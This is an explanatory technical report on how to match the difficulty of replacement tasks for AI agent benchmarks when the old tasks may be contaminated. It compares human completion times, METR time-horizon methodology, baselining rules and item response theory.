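# Matching the difficulty of replacement tasks for AI agents using human completion time, competition solve data and step counts

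## Why replacement tasks for AI agents must be equally hard

An AI agent is a language model running in software that gives it tools to run commands, edit files or browse the web, and then act on the results. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as repairing a bug in a real code repository, and report the share of tasks an agent completes. Once a benchmark's tasks and reference solutions are on the open web, they can enter the training data of later models, and a good score may then partly reflect memorization. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this contamination and defines it as exposure to evaluation material before testing. Researchers usually respond by writing replacement tasks that no model has been trained on and running the agent again.

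Suppose the agent completes 50% of the known tasks and 35% of the fresh ones. Exposure to the known tasks may have inflated the first score, or that score may be accurate and the fresh tasks harder. Either explanation would produce the same results, so an evaluator who wants to attribute the drop to inflation has to show that the fresh tasks are about as hard as the known ones. Evaluators can't observe difficulty directly, so they estimate it from features they can measure, most of which concern how humans perform on the same tasks.

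Exposure is a real concern. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from public repositories, was for a while the standard test of coding agents. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites red-teaming by OpenAI in which every frontier model tested could reproduce the reference fix, or verbatim details of the problem, for some of the tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026. It also found flawed tests in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, after an audit estimated that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken. An old set and its replacement can therefore differ in their share of defective tasks as well as in exposure, and scores alone cannot distinguish defective tasks from hard ones.

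### Why fresh agentic tasks are scarce

In an agentic task, the agent uses tools in an environment over many turns, and the evaluator grades the outcome, such as whether the repaired code passes its tests or whether the right record changed in a database. The software that gives the model its tools, manages its context and runs the loop is called the scaffold, and it affects the score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used one basic scaffold for most models but different ones for OpenAI's o1 models, because those models seemed to struggle with tool use. If the scaffold changes between the old tasks and the fresh ones, that change could also explain a drop in score from 50% to 35%.

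Tasks also come in families, groups of similar tasks whose results are correlated. One family in the suite Kwa and colleagues used consists of building crosswords of various sizes. Success on the 3×3 grid is a good predictor of success on the 5×5, so the second crossword adds less information than an unrelated task would. Kwa and colleagues weight each task in a family of *n* by 1/√*n*, so sixteen tasks in one family count as much as four unrelated tasks. A form, a term from exam testing, is a complete set of tasks that yields a score. A replacement form is a fresh set meant to stand in for an older one.

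Replacing exam questions takes fairly little work, because each item is just a question and an answer. Researchers re-created a popular set of school maths problems under the name GSM1k and, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), saw accuracy drop by up to 8%. An agentic task also needs a working environment, starter files, and a grader that accepts every correct solution and no wrong ones, and builders often get this wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven and flaws in the tasks themselves in seven. On the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returned nothing scored 38%, because some requests were deliberately impossible and the grader counted an empty response as a correct refusal.

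Finding and repairing such faults takes skilled labour. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes the repair of an existing set of 731 tasks: automated audits flagged 200 of them, 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags, and 642 tasks were kept. Building a set from scratch takes at least as much work. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) counts 1,081 submissions, 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trial runs in the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The logged agent spending was $105,933, and 555 of the submissions were closed without being accepted. Experts wrote 100 tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and keep 76 of them private. Timing people on the tasks adds further work, and Kwa and colleagues drew on 2,529 hours of human timings for a suite of 170 tasks.

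Running the agents is also slow. METR, the Berkeley research non-profit where Kwa and colleagues did their work, launches six runs per task, about 1,000 in all, and needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Builders could measure the difficulty of candidate tasks directly by running many agents on each one many times, but few have the resources, so there is interest in signs of difficulty that are easier to obtain.

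### Hard for whom

"Difficulty" covers several things that need separate names, and a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows how much they can differ. They gave a handful of real issues from one of METR's code repositories to the maintainers, outside contractors and three models from 2024. One issue required adding simple comments across ten Python files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed it in all of roughly 30 runs. On another issue that also took a maintainer five minutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score in all five of its runs, while GPT-4o scored zero in all five.

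Difficulty therefore depends on which human or model attempts the task. A difficulty proxy is a measurable feature, such as the maintainer's five minutes, that an evaluator uses in place of the unknown difficulty. Comparing an agent's results on the old and new tasks requires the two sets to be equally hard *for that agent*, apart from any effect of prior exposure. Human difficulty matters only to the extent that it tracks difficulty for the agent.

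A proxy such as human completion time explains only part of how hard a task is for models. The unexplained part is the task's residual difficulty, and it can be large. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest.

When every agent fails a task, the cause may be something other than difficulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* sorts 125 tasks that no agent had passed. Of these, 78 remained candidates for being truly unsolved. The reference solution was broken in 14, infrastructure limits explained the failures on 8, and 4 could be solved only with an exploit. Nobody had certified that the other 21 have a solution.

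Unequal difficulty can be handled by matching tasks or equating scores. To match tasks, the builder picks new ones before the test whose measured features resemble those of the old ones, for example by replacing ten tasks of about an hour each with ten others of about an hour each. To equate scores, an evaluator who has evidence that the new set is harder by a known amount converts the 35% into its equivalent on the old set after the test, so that readers can use the two scores interchangeably. This requires strict conditions that agent benchmarks have trouble meeting. If the evidence about relative difficulty comes from the scores of an agent suspected of contamination, the conversion also treats any inflation in its old score as a difference in difficulty, which hides the contamination.

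A recent audit shows how tasks can be matched in practice and how little the matching may settle. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired tasks from SWE-bench Verified with bug fixes from the same repositories that were never in the benchmark. The two tasks in each pair were dated at most a year apart, and differed by at most one in the number of files changed and by at most 200 words in issue length. The models had no tools and only had to name the files the fix would change, so this was a test of memory and not a full agentic run. Over 100 pairs, GPT-4.1 named the right file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the controls. The 95% interval for that ten-point gap runs from −3 to +23, which includes zero. Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because human screeners had chosen the benchmark's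 issues for being well specified, and because the control fixes were also public and models may have trained on them too.

*FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published scientific findings. It compares each model's performance on findings published before and after its training cutoff, within bands of similar difficulty, and reports no consistent advantage for the older ones. This is mildly reassuring, but the samples in each band are small. Also, if the newer findings were easier than the others in their band, the difference in difficulty would hide any advantage from having seen the older findings in training.

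### Human proxies and the success curve

Work on agents often uses three human proxies for task difficulty. Human completion time is the time a person with relevant skills takes to finish a task, which evaluators clock or estimate. Capture-the-flag contests, in which teams race to break into deliberately vulnerable systems, provide first solve time (the time until the first team solves a challenge) and solve rate (the share of teams that solve it). A step count is the number of separate actions or subgoals on the way to a solution, used on the assumption that each step is another chance to fail. Features of the solution, such as the patch required for a software fix, are similar to step counts, and *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) examines them as predictors of agent success.

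Completion time is the proxy with an explicit formula attached. Kwa and colleagues summarise a model, together with its scaffold, by its time horizon: the human completion time of tasks at which they predict that it will succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. (The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. It is not the time for which the agent itself works.) The probability of success on any other task then follows a curve:

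p = sigmoid( slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task time) ), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The difference of logarithms is the number of doublings between the task's human time and the horizon. When the two times are equal, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The slope measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At a slope of 0.6, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, 0.6 is roughly the average slope for the software and research tasks of the original study. When most models on a benchmark have slopes below 0.25, so that each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, METR considers the link with human time too weak for a horizon to mean much.

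Anyone who takes a slope from the literature has to check the base of the logarithm. Kwa and colleagues write only "log". Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use base 2, as does METR's comparison of domains. But METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the 80% horizon that holds only for natural logarithms. A slope of 0.6 per doubling equals about 0.87 per natural-log unit (0.6 divided by 0.693). It puts a model's 80% horizon at about a fifth of its 50% horizon, in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. Misreading the 0.6 as a natural-log slope would put the 80% horizon at a tenth of the 50% horizon. All slopes from here on are per doubling.

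Suppose the agent from the opening example has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The known tasks take people 60 minutes, so the agent should complete half of them, and it does. The builder of the replacement form chose tasks labeled as taking 60 minutes, but they actually take people 120 minutes. That is one doubling beyond the horizon, so the agent's expected score is sigmoid(−0.6) = 0.354, or about 35%. The wrong labels cause the whole fifteen-point drop, since the score on the known tasks was not inflated.

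| Real human time of fresh tasks with a 60-minute label | Expected success at slope 0.6 | Expected success at slope 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 65% | 56% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 35% | 44% |
| 180 minutes | 28% | 40% |
| 240 minutes | 23% | 38% |

Errors of this size are common for single tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Independent errors partly cancel across the tasks in a form, but a shared bias does not. Such a bias can easily arise, for example when people who know the code set the times for one form and outsiders set them for the other.

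In the right-hand column, a label that is off by a factor of two changes the result by only six points, because at a slope of 0.25 human time only weakly predicts what the agent can do. Matching on human time therefore does little to make the forms equally hard, and they can still differ in difficulty for reasons that completion times don't capture.

The top row matters as much as the third. If the fresh tasks really take 30 minutes, an agent should score 65% on them without prior exposure. If exposure to the known tasks has raised its score on those from 50% to 65%, the two scores match, and the evaluator wrongly concludes that the old benchmark is clean.

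In March 2026, METR recomputed each model's time horizon without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the roughly 230 tasks in its suite. For most models the 50% horizon changed by 5–10%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, even though the horizon calculation already accounts for each task's human completion time. Nearly all of the difference came from five public machine-learning engineering problems, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar optimisation problems in other tests. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how far a few tasks can move a horizon. That may well be right, but the five problems were both public and optimisation work, so removing them cannot show which of the two caused the drop.

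## How expert completion time is measured

A label such as "60 minutes" depends on decisions about whom to time, when to start the clock, which attempts to count and how to average them. Careful people decide these things differently, so the same task gets different labels. METR's procedure is a good example because its staff have published both the rules and their doubts about them.

METR's original suite combined three sets of tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems. METR wrote the other 66 tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions), which are single steps that take seconds, such as identifying the file most likely to contain a password. The timing rules differ between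 sets. HCAST matters most here because its tasks cover the range from minutes to hours, where a replacement form for an agentic benchmark would usually fall.

### From a contractor's attempt to a label

A timed human attempt under controlled conditions is a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. METR hires contractors as baseliners and describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. According to METR's job posting for baseliners, *Contractor Software Engineers*, formal credentials were optional, but applicants had to do well on a paid sample task that METR expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours.

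Baseliners work on the same platform as the agents, generally with the same instructions and tools. The platform records screen and audio so that reviewers can catch cheating. Under the posting's rules, baseliners may search the internet but not use language models. The clock stops for breaks, and METR expects people to work quickly the rest of the time.

The pay rewards speed. The posting offers $100 an hour. Baseliners who succeed also get a bonus of $50 for each hour the task takes baseliners on average, and the fastest of them gets another $100 per average hour. On a task that averages four hours, the bonus would be $600 for the fastest successful baseliner and $200 for any others who succeed. Those who fail get only the hourly rate, unless everyone fails, in which case METR splits the bonus. This should make successful attempts quick, but it also affects who succeeds. Kwa and colleagues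 acknowledge that a contractor with doubts about a task could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, then moving on to another task.

HCAST times include time spent reading instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task labeled as ten minutes can therefore involve between two and a half and seven and a half minutes of actual work. The baseliners also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of details, such as how to forward a network port, that a language model would seldom need to look up.

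On SWAA tasks, even a few seconds of overhead would badly distort the measurement. METR employees did these baselines in a custom web app that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer.

Every RE-Bench problem has an eight-hour label because METR gave people eight hours to get the highest score they could. METR then set the score an agent must reach at the average for people who had worked seven to nine hours. These people could use AI tools, so the required score may be too high for an unaided person. The RE-Bench label records a time limit, so it isn't equivalent to an eight-hour label from timed HCAST attempts, which records how long successful people needed.

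### What happens to failed attempts

METR computes the completion-time label from successful attempts only. Kwa and colleagues report 286 successful attempts. Their paper gives the total number of attempts as about 460 in one passage and as 558, including RE-Bench, in another, so between 51% and 62% of attempts succeeded.

Excluding failed attempts shortens the time labels, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up or run out of time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates this with two hypothetical tasks. One takes people between one and ten hours and the other between one and 100 hours, with every duration in each range equally likely. METR in effect cut most attempts off at eight hours. The people who finish in time would average about four hours on either task, so both would get about the same label, although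 78% of people would finish the first and only 7% the second.

Kwa and colleagues adopted the rule because estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with time would have required far more baselines than they could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures from causes that don't apply to models, such as lacking the right expertise, being interrupted or getting bored. They acknowledge that the rule biases the time labels downward, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeed.

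Estimates of completion time can also include failed attempts. METR mentions survival analysis, a statistical method that would treat a failed three-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. In its comparison of domains, METR used a cruder correction, dividing the human time by the human success rate. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks where people succeed 72% of the time, this lengthens every time label by 38%. METR did not apply the correction to its own suite, arguing that many of the failures there happened for reasons irrelevant to models.

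Kwa and colleagues fitted the same curve to METR's human baseliners as to models and found that the humans had a time horizon of around 1.5 hours, meaning they succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. One might expect a horizon of about eight hours, since METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the 1.5-hour figure is artificially low and attribute it to the pay scheme. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives the baseliners' failures more weight, and argues that even this imperfect human record is a better yardstick for progress than requiring models to have the same success rate at every task length.

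METR's explanation fits the incentives it describes, but paying a comparable group to persist would test it directly. Even if it is wrong, the time labels on long tasks come from the minority who kept going and finished. If another benchmark's pay keeps more people working, its labels will include times from slower finishers and will therefore be longer for tasks of the same difficulty.

### Averages and estimates

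When several people succeed, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times. For two people who need 30 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the arithmetic mean is 75. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and because it predicts model performance better. METR estimates that using arithmetic means would raise the averages across its data by about 25%, similar to the difference in this example.

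Some tasks have no successful baseline, so researchers estimated the time for 21 HCAST tasks in the original suite, using information such as the length of similar tasks and of quality-assurance runs, in which someone tries out the task under looser conditions. METR paid authors more for longer tasks. Its call for new tasks, *Bounty*, set a base price of three times the estimated cost of having a human complete the task. The task author quoted above had to recruit a tester, and both earned more the more hours the tester reported. The author vouches for their own honesty but still distrusts the arrangement. In METR's data, the easy version of that author's task is listed at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

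The same author redid METR's analysis without the estimated tasks and found that the overall trend in time horizons hardly changed. One suggested explanation was that models failed most of the estimated tasks, so errors in the estimates had little influence on the fitted curves. This was reassuring in 2025, but it is much less so now that frontier models complete many long tasks and more of the long tasks have only estimated times. METR timed people on six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in its original suite, but it has baselines for only five of the 31 such tasks in its 2026 suite. Cost is the obvious obstacle, and a METR author replying to the task author's post said that over $150,000 was spent on baselines for the original paper.

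Labels also change after publication. METR revised the human times of 26 tasks between the two versions of the suite, including 13 tasks whose definitions did not change. A builder matching new tasks to an old form's labels needs to know which version of the labels the form used.

### How far off a single label can be

People who finish the same task often take very different times. To measure this spread, METR assumed that the time of each successful attempt equals the task's true length multiplied by a random log-normal factor, with the same spread for every task. From tasks with several successful baselines, it estimated that the natural logarithm of this factor has a standard deviation of 0.78. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so under this model 80% of successful attempts take within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or 2.7, of the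 true length. This is the factor of about three given earlier for single attempts.

To check its estimates, METR used tasks that had been estimated before anyone timed them, and treated the later baselines as the truth. The standard deviation was 1.05, which gives the factor of about four. This check was possible only for tasks that somebody later finished. METR relies on estimates for tasks that nobody attempted or finished, and the errors there may well be larger.

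More baselines reduce the noise, but most METR tasks have few. With *n* successful attempts, the standard deviation of the label is 0.78/√*n*, so 80% of labels are within a factor of 2.0 of the truth for two attempts and 1.6 for four.

It is unclear whether the long labels are too short or too long. Kwa and colleagues expect them to be too short, because failed attempts were discarded. In a later analysis of the noise, METR expects most of the longest ones to be too long, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR also warns that its times generally probably exceed the time an expert would need, because the baseliners know less about a task's context than a professional who does equivalent work in a day job. None of these analyses estimates the net effect.

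### Whose time counts

That last warning is based partly on the experiment described earlier, which used issues from METR's own code repository. Kwa and colleagues chose them because they were recent, real work that no model could have trained on. Maintainers graded every solution as they would a colleague's. They gave 1 to a solution they could merge unchanged, 0.75 to one with small blemishes, 0.25 to one that needed minor changes before merging, and 0 to one that needed a fundamental rewrite. Four issues have both a maintainer time and a contractor time.

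| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor (score) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a crash caused by a missing file | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Correct the weights in a resampling step | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half of a two-part issue | 5 min | 69 min (1, on a slight variant) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

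The contractors took between 5.5 and 18.6 times as long as the maintainers. On the resampling issue, the contractor's work was not good enough to merge, so an acceptable fix would have taken a contractor more than 113 minutes.

To compare how well the two times predict the models' performance, we can use each model's horizon on the main suite, which was about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for this version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1. With those horizons and a slope of 0.6, the success curve gives the following average success rates over the four issues.

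| Model | Expected from maintainer times | Expected from contractor times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 28% | 36% |
| o1 | 80% | 33% | 43% |

Predictions based on contractor times come much closer for all three models, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' conclusion. The evidence is thin because it covers four issues, with one contractor attempt on each, and the scores include partial credit. But the two predictions are so far apart that these flaws are unlikely to reverse the result.

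On the comments issue, contractor time still predicts o1's success better than maintainer time does, but not well. The predicted success rate is 86% based on the maintainer's five minutes and 32% based on the contractor's 93 minutes. o1 failed all eight runs. Contractors and models also seem to have struggled for different reasons. The contractors often had to learn unfamiliar tools, such as DVC, a program for managing data files. The models knew the tools well but had trouble with the larger context of a working codebase. So contractor time may track model success on average without measuring what makes the work hard for a model, and it may not predict success as well on another repository.

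METR designed its HCAST tasks to need little context, which should narrow the gap in completion time between insiders and outsiders. The gap may be wider for bug fixes taken from live repositories, which were not designed this way and which a builder would collect to replace SWE-bench Verified.

### What "under 15 minutes" means in SWE-bench Verified

The time labels in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates rather than measured times. Annotators read each issue and sorted it into one of four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. They estimated the time for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Such an engineer would know the code better than METR's contractors, who have never seen it, but less well than its maintainers, who know it thoroughly.

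Kwa and colleagues checked the bands by having their own baseliners attempt six of the tasks. Four tasks from the under-15-minute band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, over eight times the 3.9 minutes used to represent that band in their analysis. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours each, and their average of 132 minutes was close to the band's representative value of 120.

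Six tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a fixed amount of time spent learning the code would produce this result. An extra half hour turns a four-minute fix into a 34-minute one but makes a two-hour task only 25% longer. If that is the explanation, no single factor can convert annotator times into contractor times, because the right factor depends on the length of the task.

The mismatch shows up in the models' horizons. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's suite and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 39 and 51 minutes, respectively. The weaker models' horizons lie among the easy tasks, where the labels seem to be furthest below contractor time. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this helps explain why horizons appeared to double about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified in 2024, compared with every 143 days on METR's suite.

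### Timing rules in newer benchmarks

In newer benchmarks, estimates of completion time have been both too high and too low. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work built by former bankers, consultants, lawyers and others, independent experts completed 96 tasks from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the task writers had estimated 1.70, which is 24% too high. (The paper gives 33%, which corresponds to its estimate of 1.82 hours for the benchmark as a whole.) For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling, a finance professional estimated an average of 12.5 hours per task, but the analysts who did the work took more than 18, with a range from 6.5 to 35. The paper attributes the gap partly to the estimator assuming efficient work in a familiar routine, and partly to extras such as slide decks and the need to follow an external grading scheme.

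Estimates can be too high by a quarter in one benchmark and too low by almost a third in another. If a builder matched tasks from these two benchmarks by estimated time, their actual completion times would differ by a factor of about 1.8.

Rules for timed attempts vary just as much. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, asked people to spend no more than five hours per challenge and to report their own time. It told them that their answer would not affect their pay, and asked those hired through the freelance platform Upwork to run a screen-capturing time tracker. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, collected 733 human attempts. Like METR, it kept only the correct attempts, 495 in this case, but it used the mean active time rather than the geometric mean. *Measuring Progress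 Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people and AI systems the same instructions and tools, and recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such people would need much longer than METR's contractors for most software tasks, and might be unable to finish them.

The rule on AI assistance is probably the hardest to hold constant. *ABC-Bench* forbids assistance unless a challenge explicitly allows it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours, and let them use the coding assistant Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Times recorded this way depend partly on the assistant and will shrink as assistants improve. But under a ban, engineers who now work with an assistant every day may be slower than the people METR timed for its original suite, in which case the same task would get a longer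 label today.

Some researchers have asked a model to estimate how long a task would take a person. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) did this for work done by seven of METR's technical staff, but had only 34 known times to check the estimates against, and cautions that they may not generalise. It also notes that people mostly do tasks they specialise in, so they finish faster than the average experienced engineer whose time the model was asked to estimate.

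Readers can allow for such differences only if builders report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a summary that includes a human baseline to state at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the summary must also describe how participants were motivated and how long they spent on a typical question.

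### Rules that two forms must share

METR thinks applying a reasonable convention consistently matters more than the choice of convention. For two forms, that means settling each of the following points the same way for the old and new tasks.

| Decision | METR's rule for HCAST | A different rule in use |
|---|---|---|
| People | Skilled contractors new to the code | Engineer with a few hours in the codebase (SWE-bench Verified) |
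| AI assistance | Forbidden | Allowed (*AppSci-Bench*, RE-Bench) |
| Clock | Includes reading the instructions, stops for breaks | Starts after the general instructions (SWAA) |
| Pay | Bonuses for success and for speed | Same pay whatever the time (*ABC-Bench*) |
| Time limit | In effect eight hours for most attempts | Five hours (*ABC-Bench*) |
| Failed attempts | Discarded | Label divided by success rate (METR, for OSWorld) |
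| Averaging | Geometric mean | Mean (*Think Fast*) |
| Tasks without a baseline | Researchers' estimate | Estimate by a finance professional (*FrontierFinance*) |

Both forms must also use the same standard of success. HCAST gives the human baseliner and the agent the same target score, and a form with a more lenient target would have shorter completion times for the same work. At each task length, both forms should have the same proportion of estimated to baselined times, because estimates are noisier and can have their own bias.

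Often the old form's rules are undocumented, or nobody can reproduce them, for example because they required engineers unused to AI assistants. The builder can then set aside the old labels and have one group of people attempt a random mix of old and new tasks without knowing which is which. *APEX-Agents* re-timed a fifth of its tasks, and a sample of that size might reveal a large shared bias. But if the old tasks are public, a baseliner with internet access may find the published solution, and the leak that made the replacement necessary would then shorten the human times on the old form too.

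## How well completion time predicts model success

Completion times are comparable between two forms that follow the same timing rules, but matching them makes the forms equally hard for an agent only if tasks that take people equally long are also about equally hard for models. Human time predicts model success well across METR's whole suite, which runs from one-second questions to 30-hour projects. It is a much weaker predictor among tasks of similar length, which are the ones a builder has to choose between.

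### From one second to 30 hours

Kwa and colleagues ran 16 models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task in the original suite. They averaged each task's success rate across the models and fitted a straight line to those averages against the logarithm of human time. The line explains about 80% of the variation in success (R² = 0.80, though the chart's caption gives 0.83). Their wording implies that each data point is a single task. If they had instead averaged bands of tasks before fitting the line, most of the scatter would have disappeared and a high R² would have meant much less.

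Averaging over models also removes some scatter, because each point pools more than 100 runs and so lucky runs and the quirks of individual models largely cancel. A line fitted to a single agent would probably have a lower R², which matters to an evaluator who suspects that one agent has seen the old tasks and wants to predict that agent's results.

The mix of tasks in the suite also improves the fit. SWAA tasks take up to 30 seconds, HCAST tasks start at one minute, and success drops abruptly between them. GPT-4o averaged 98% on SWAA and 30% on HCAST. The two sets also differ in format. An SWAA task is a single question that the model answers directly, while an HCAST task requires it to use tools over many turns. Some of the 80% therefore probably reflects the change of format, which doesn't help a builder compare one HCAST task with another.

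Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, reach almost the same number by a different route. They use item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates task difficulty and test-taker ability together from a table of successes and failures. In their version, the probability that a model solves a task is:

p = sigmoid( a × (θ − b) )

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. The formula does not include human time. Liu and colleagues fitted it to results from METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (professional work) and Cybench (hacking challenges). About half of the model-task pairs had a result. Across the METR tasks, they found a linear relation between difficulty and the logarithm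 of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time.

This shows that the relation holds with a better measure of difficulty than the average success rate, which barely distinguishes among tasks that nearly every model passes, or among those that nearly every model fails. It isn't independent confirmation, because the results on METR's tasks are the ones METR had released.

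An R² of 0.81 over such a long range is also compatible with large errors. If METR's tasks covered the range evenly on a log scale, the standard deviation of the errors would be about 2.1 doublings. Human times predicted from model difficulty would then be wrong by a factor of more than four for about a third of the tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on tasks from outside METR's suite. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times increase with each of the annotators' time bands. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions fell within a factor of two of the first solve time, but R² was only 0.45. Both results could occur if most of the challenges had similar solve times, in which case a constant guess would also fall within a factor of two for most of them. Liu and colleagues excluded every challenge that no model had solved, because IRT can't reliably estimate the difficulty of such tasks.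 Those probably include many of the longest challenges, so the test doesn't cover the range a builder would most want tested.

### What remains within a narrow range

A builder replacing a one-hour task would realistically consider candidates that take people perhaps 30 minutes to two hours. That range spans two doublings, compared with roughly 17 between one second and 30 hours.

R² depends heavily on the range of human completion times in the data. If tasks are spread evenly over that range on a log scale, success falls by the same amount with each doubling of human time, and the scatter around the line is equally large everywhere, then the variation that time explains is proportional to the square of the range in doublings. An R² of 0.80 means the explained variation is four times the scatter. Cutting the range from 17 doublings to two leaves the scatter unchanged but divides the explained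 variation by (17/2)², or about 72, so it is now 4/72, or 0.055, of the scatter. R² therefore falls to 0.055/1.055, or about 0.05.

| Longest time divided by shortest | Doublings | R² |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 (whole suite) | 17 | 0.80 |
| 256 | 8 | 0.47 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |

The line has the same slope in every row, so a form of two-hour tasks is still harder on average than a form of one-hour tasks. But for two tasks from the same narrow band, the difference in human time barely helps predict which will be harder for models.

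The assumptions are only roughly true. Most models since GPT-4 pass nearly every SWAA task, so the scatter is small among those tasks and must be larger than average among the longer ones. The jump between SWAA and HCAST also makes the overall line steeper than the decline within HCAST alone. Both effects would make the real R² within a band lower than the table's figure. But a single agent's success falls more steeply near its own horizon than the average over models as different as GPT-2 and o3, which would make the real R² higher.

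Noise in the time labels weakens the prediction further. METR estimates that the noise in a single timed attempt has a standard deviation of 1.13 doublings, about twice the 0.58 doublings for times spread evenly over a fourfold range. If each label came from one attempt, the order of tasks within that range would be largely random.

Few results have been published for narrow bands of human time, but one case, described earlier, is GPT-5's record on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always solved about a third of them and never solved another third. This band spans one doubling of human time, so at a slope of 0.6, time can shift the expected success rate across it by at most 15 percentage points, while the actual rates range from 0% to 100%. By a rough calculation, time would explain about 1% of the variation between these tasks. If a builder replaced one task from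 this band with another chosen at random, there would be about a 22% chance that GPT-5 always solved one and never solved the other.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate did not fall steadily as tasks got longer. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, reports that the model succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks in the one-to-two-hour range, give or take 15 points, and on none in the two-to-four-hour range. Kwa and colleagues report that it also completed some tasks of more than four hours. METR put the model's horizon at 59 minutes. With that horizon and a slope of 0.6, the success curve predicts about 42% in the middle of the shorter band and 29% in the middle of the longer one. The post objects that people draw large conclusions from just 14 samples. That is a fair objection to the horizon, but the small sample also limits what anyone can conclude from the two bands.

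A task that is unusually hard for its length for one model tends to be unusually hard for others as well. Kwa and colleagues correlated the success rates of each pair of models across tasks and found an average correlation of 0.71. They then calculated each model's excess success on each task, which is the difference between its actual success and the success predicted from human time, as a proportion of the prediction. The excess success of different models still correlated at 0.38. If a builder happens to pick several unusually hard tasks for the new form, nearly every model will score lower on it, including models that never saw the old form.

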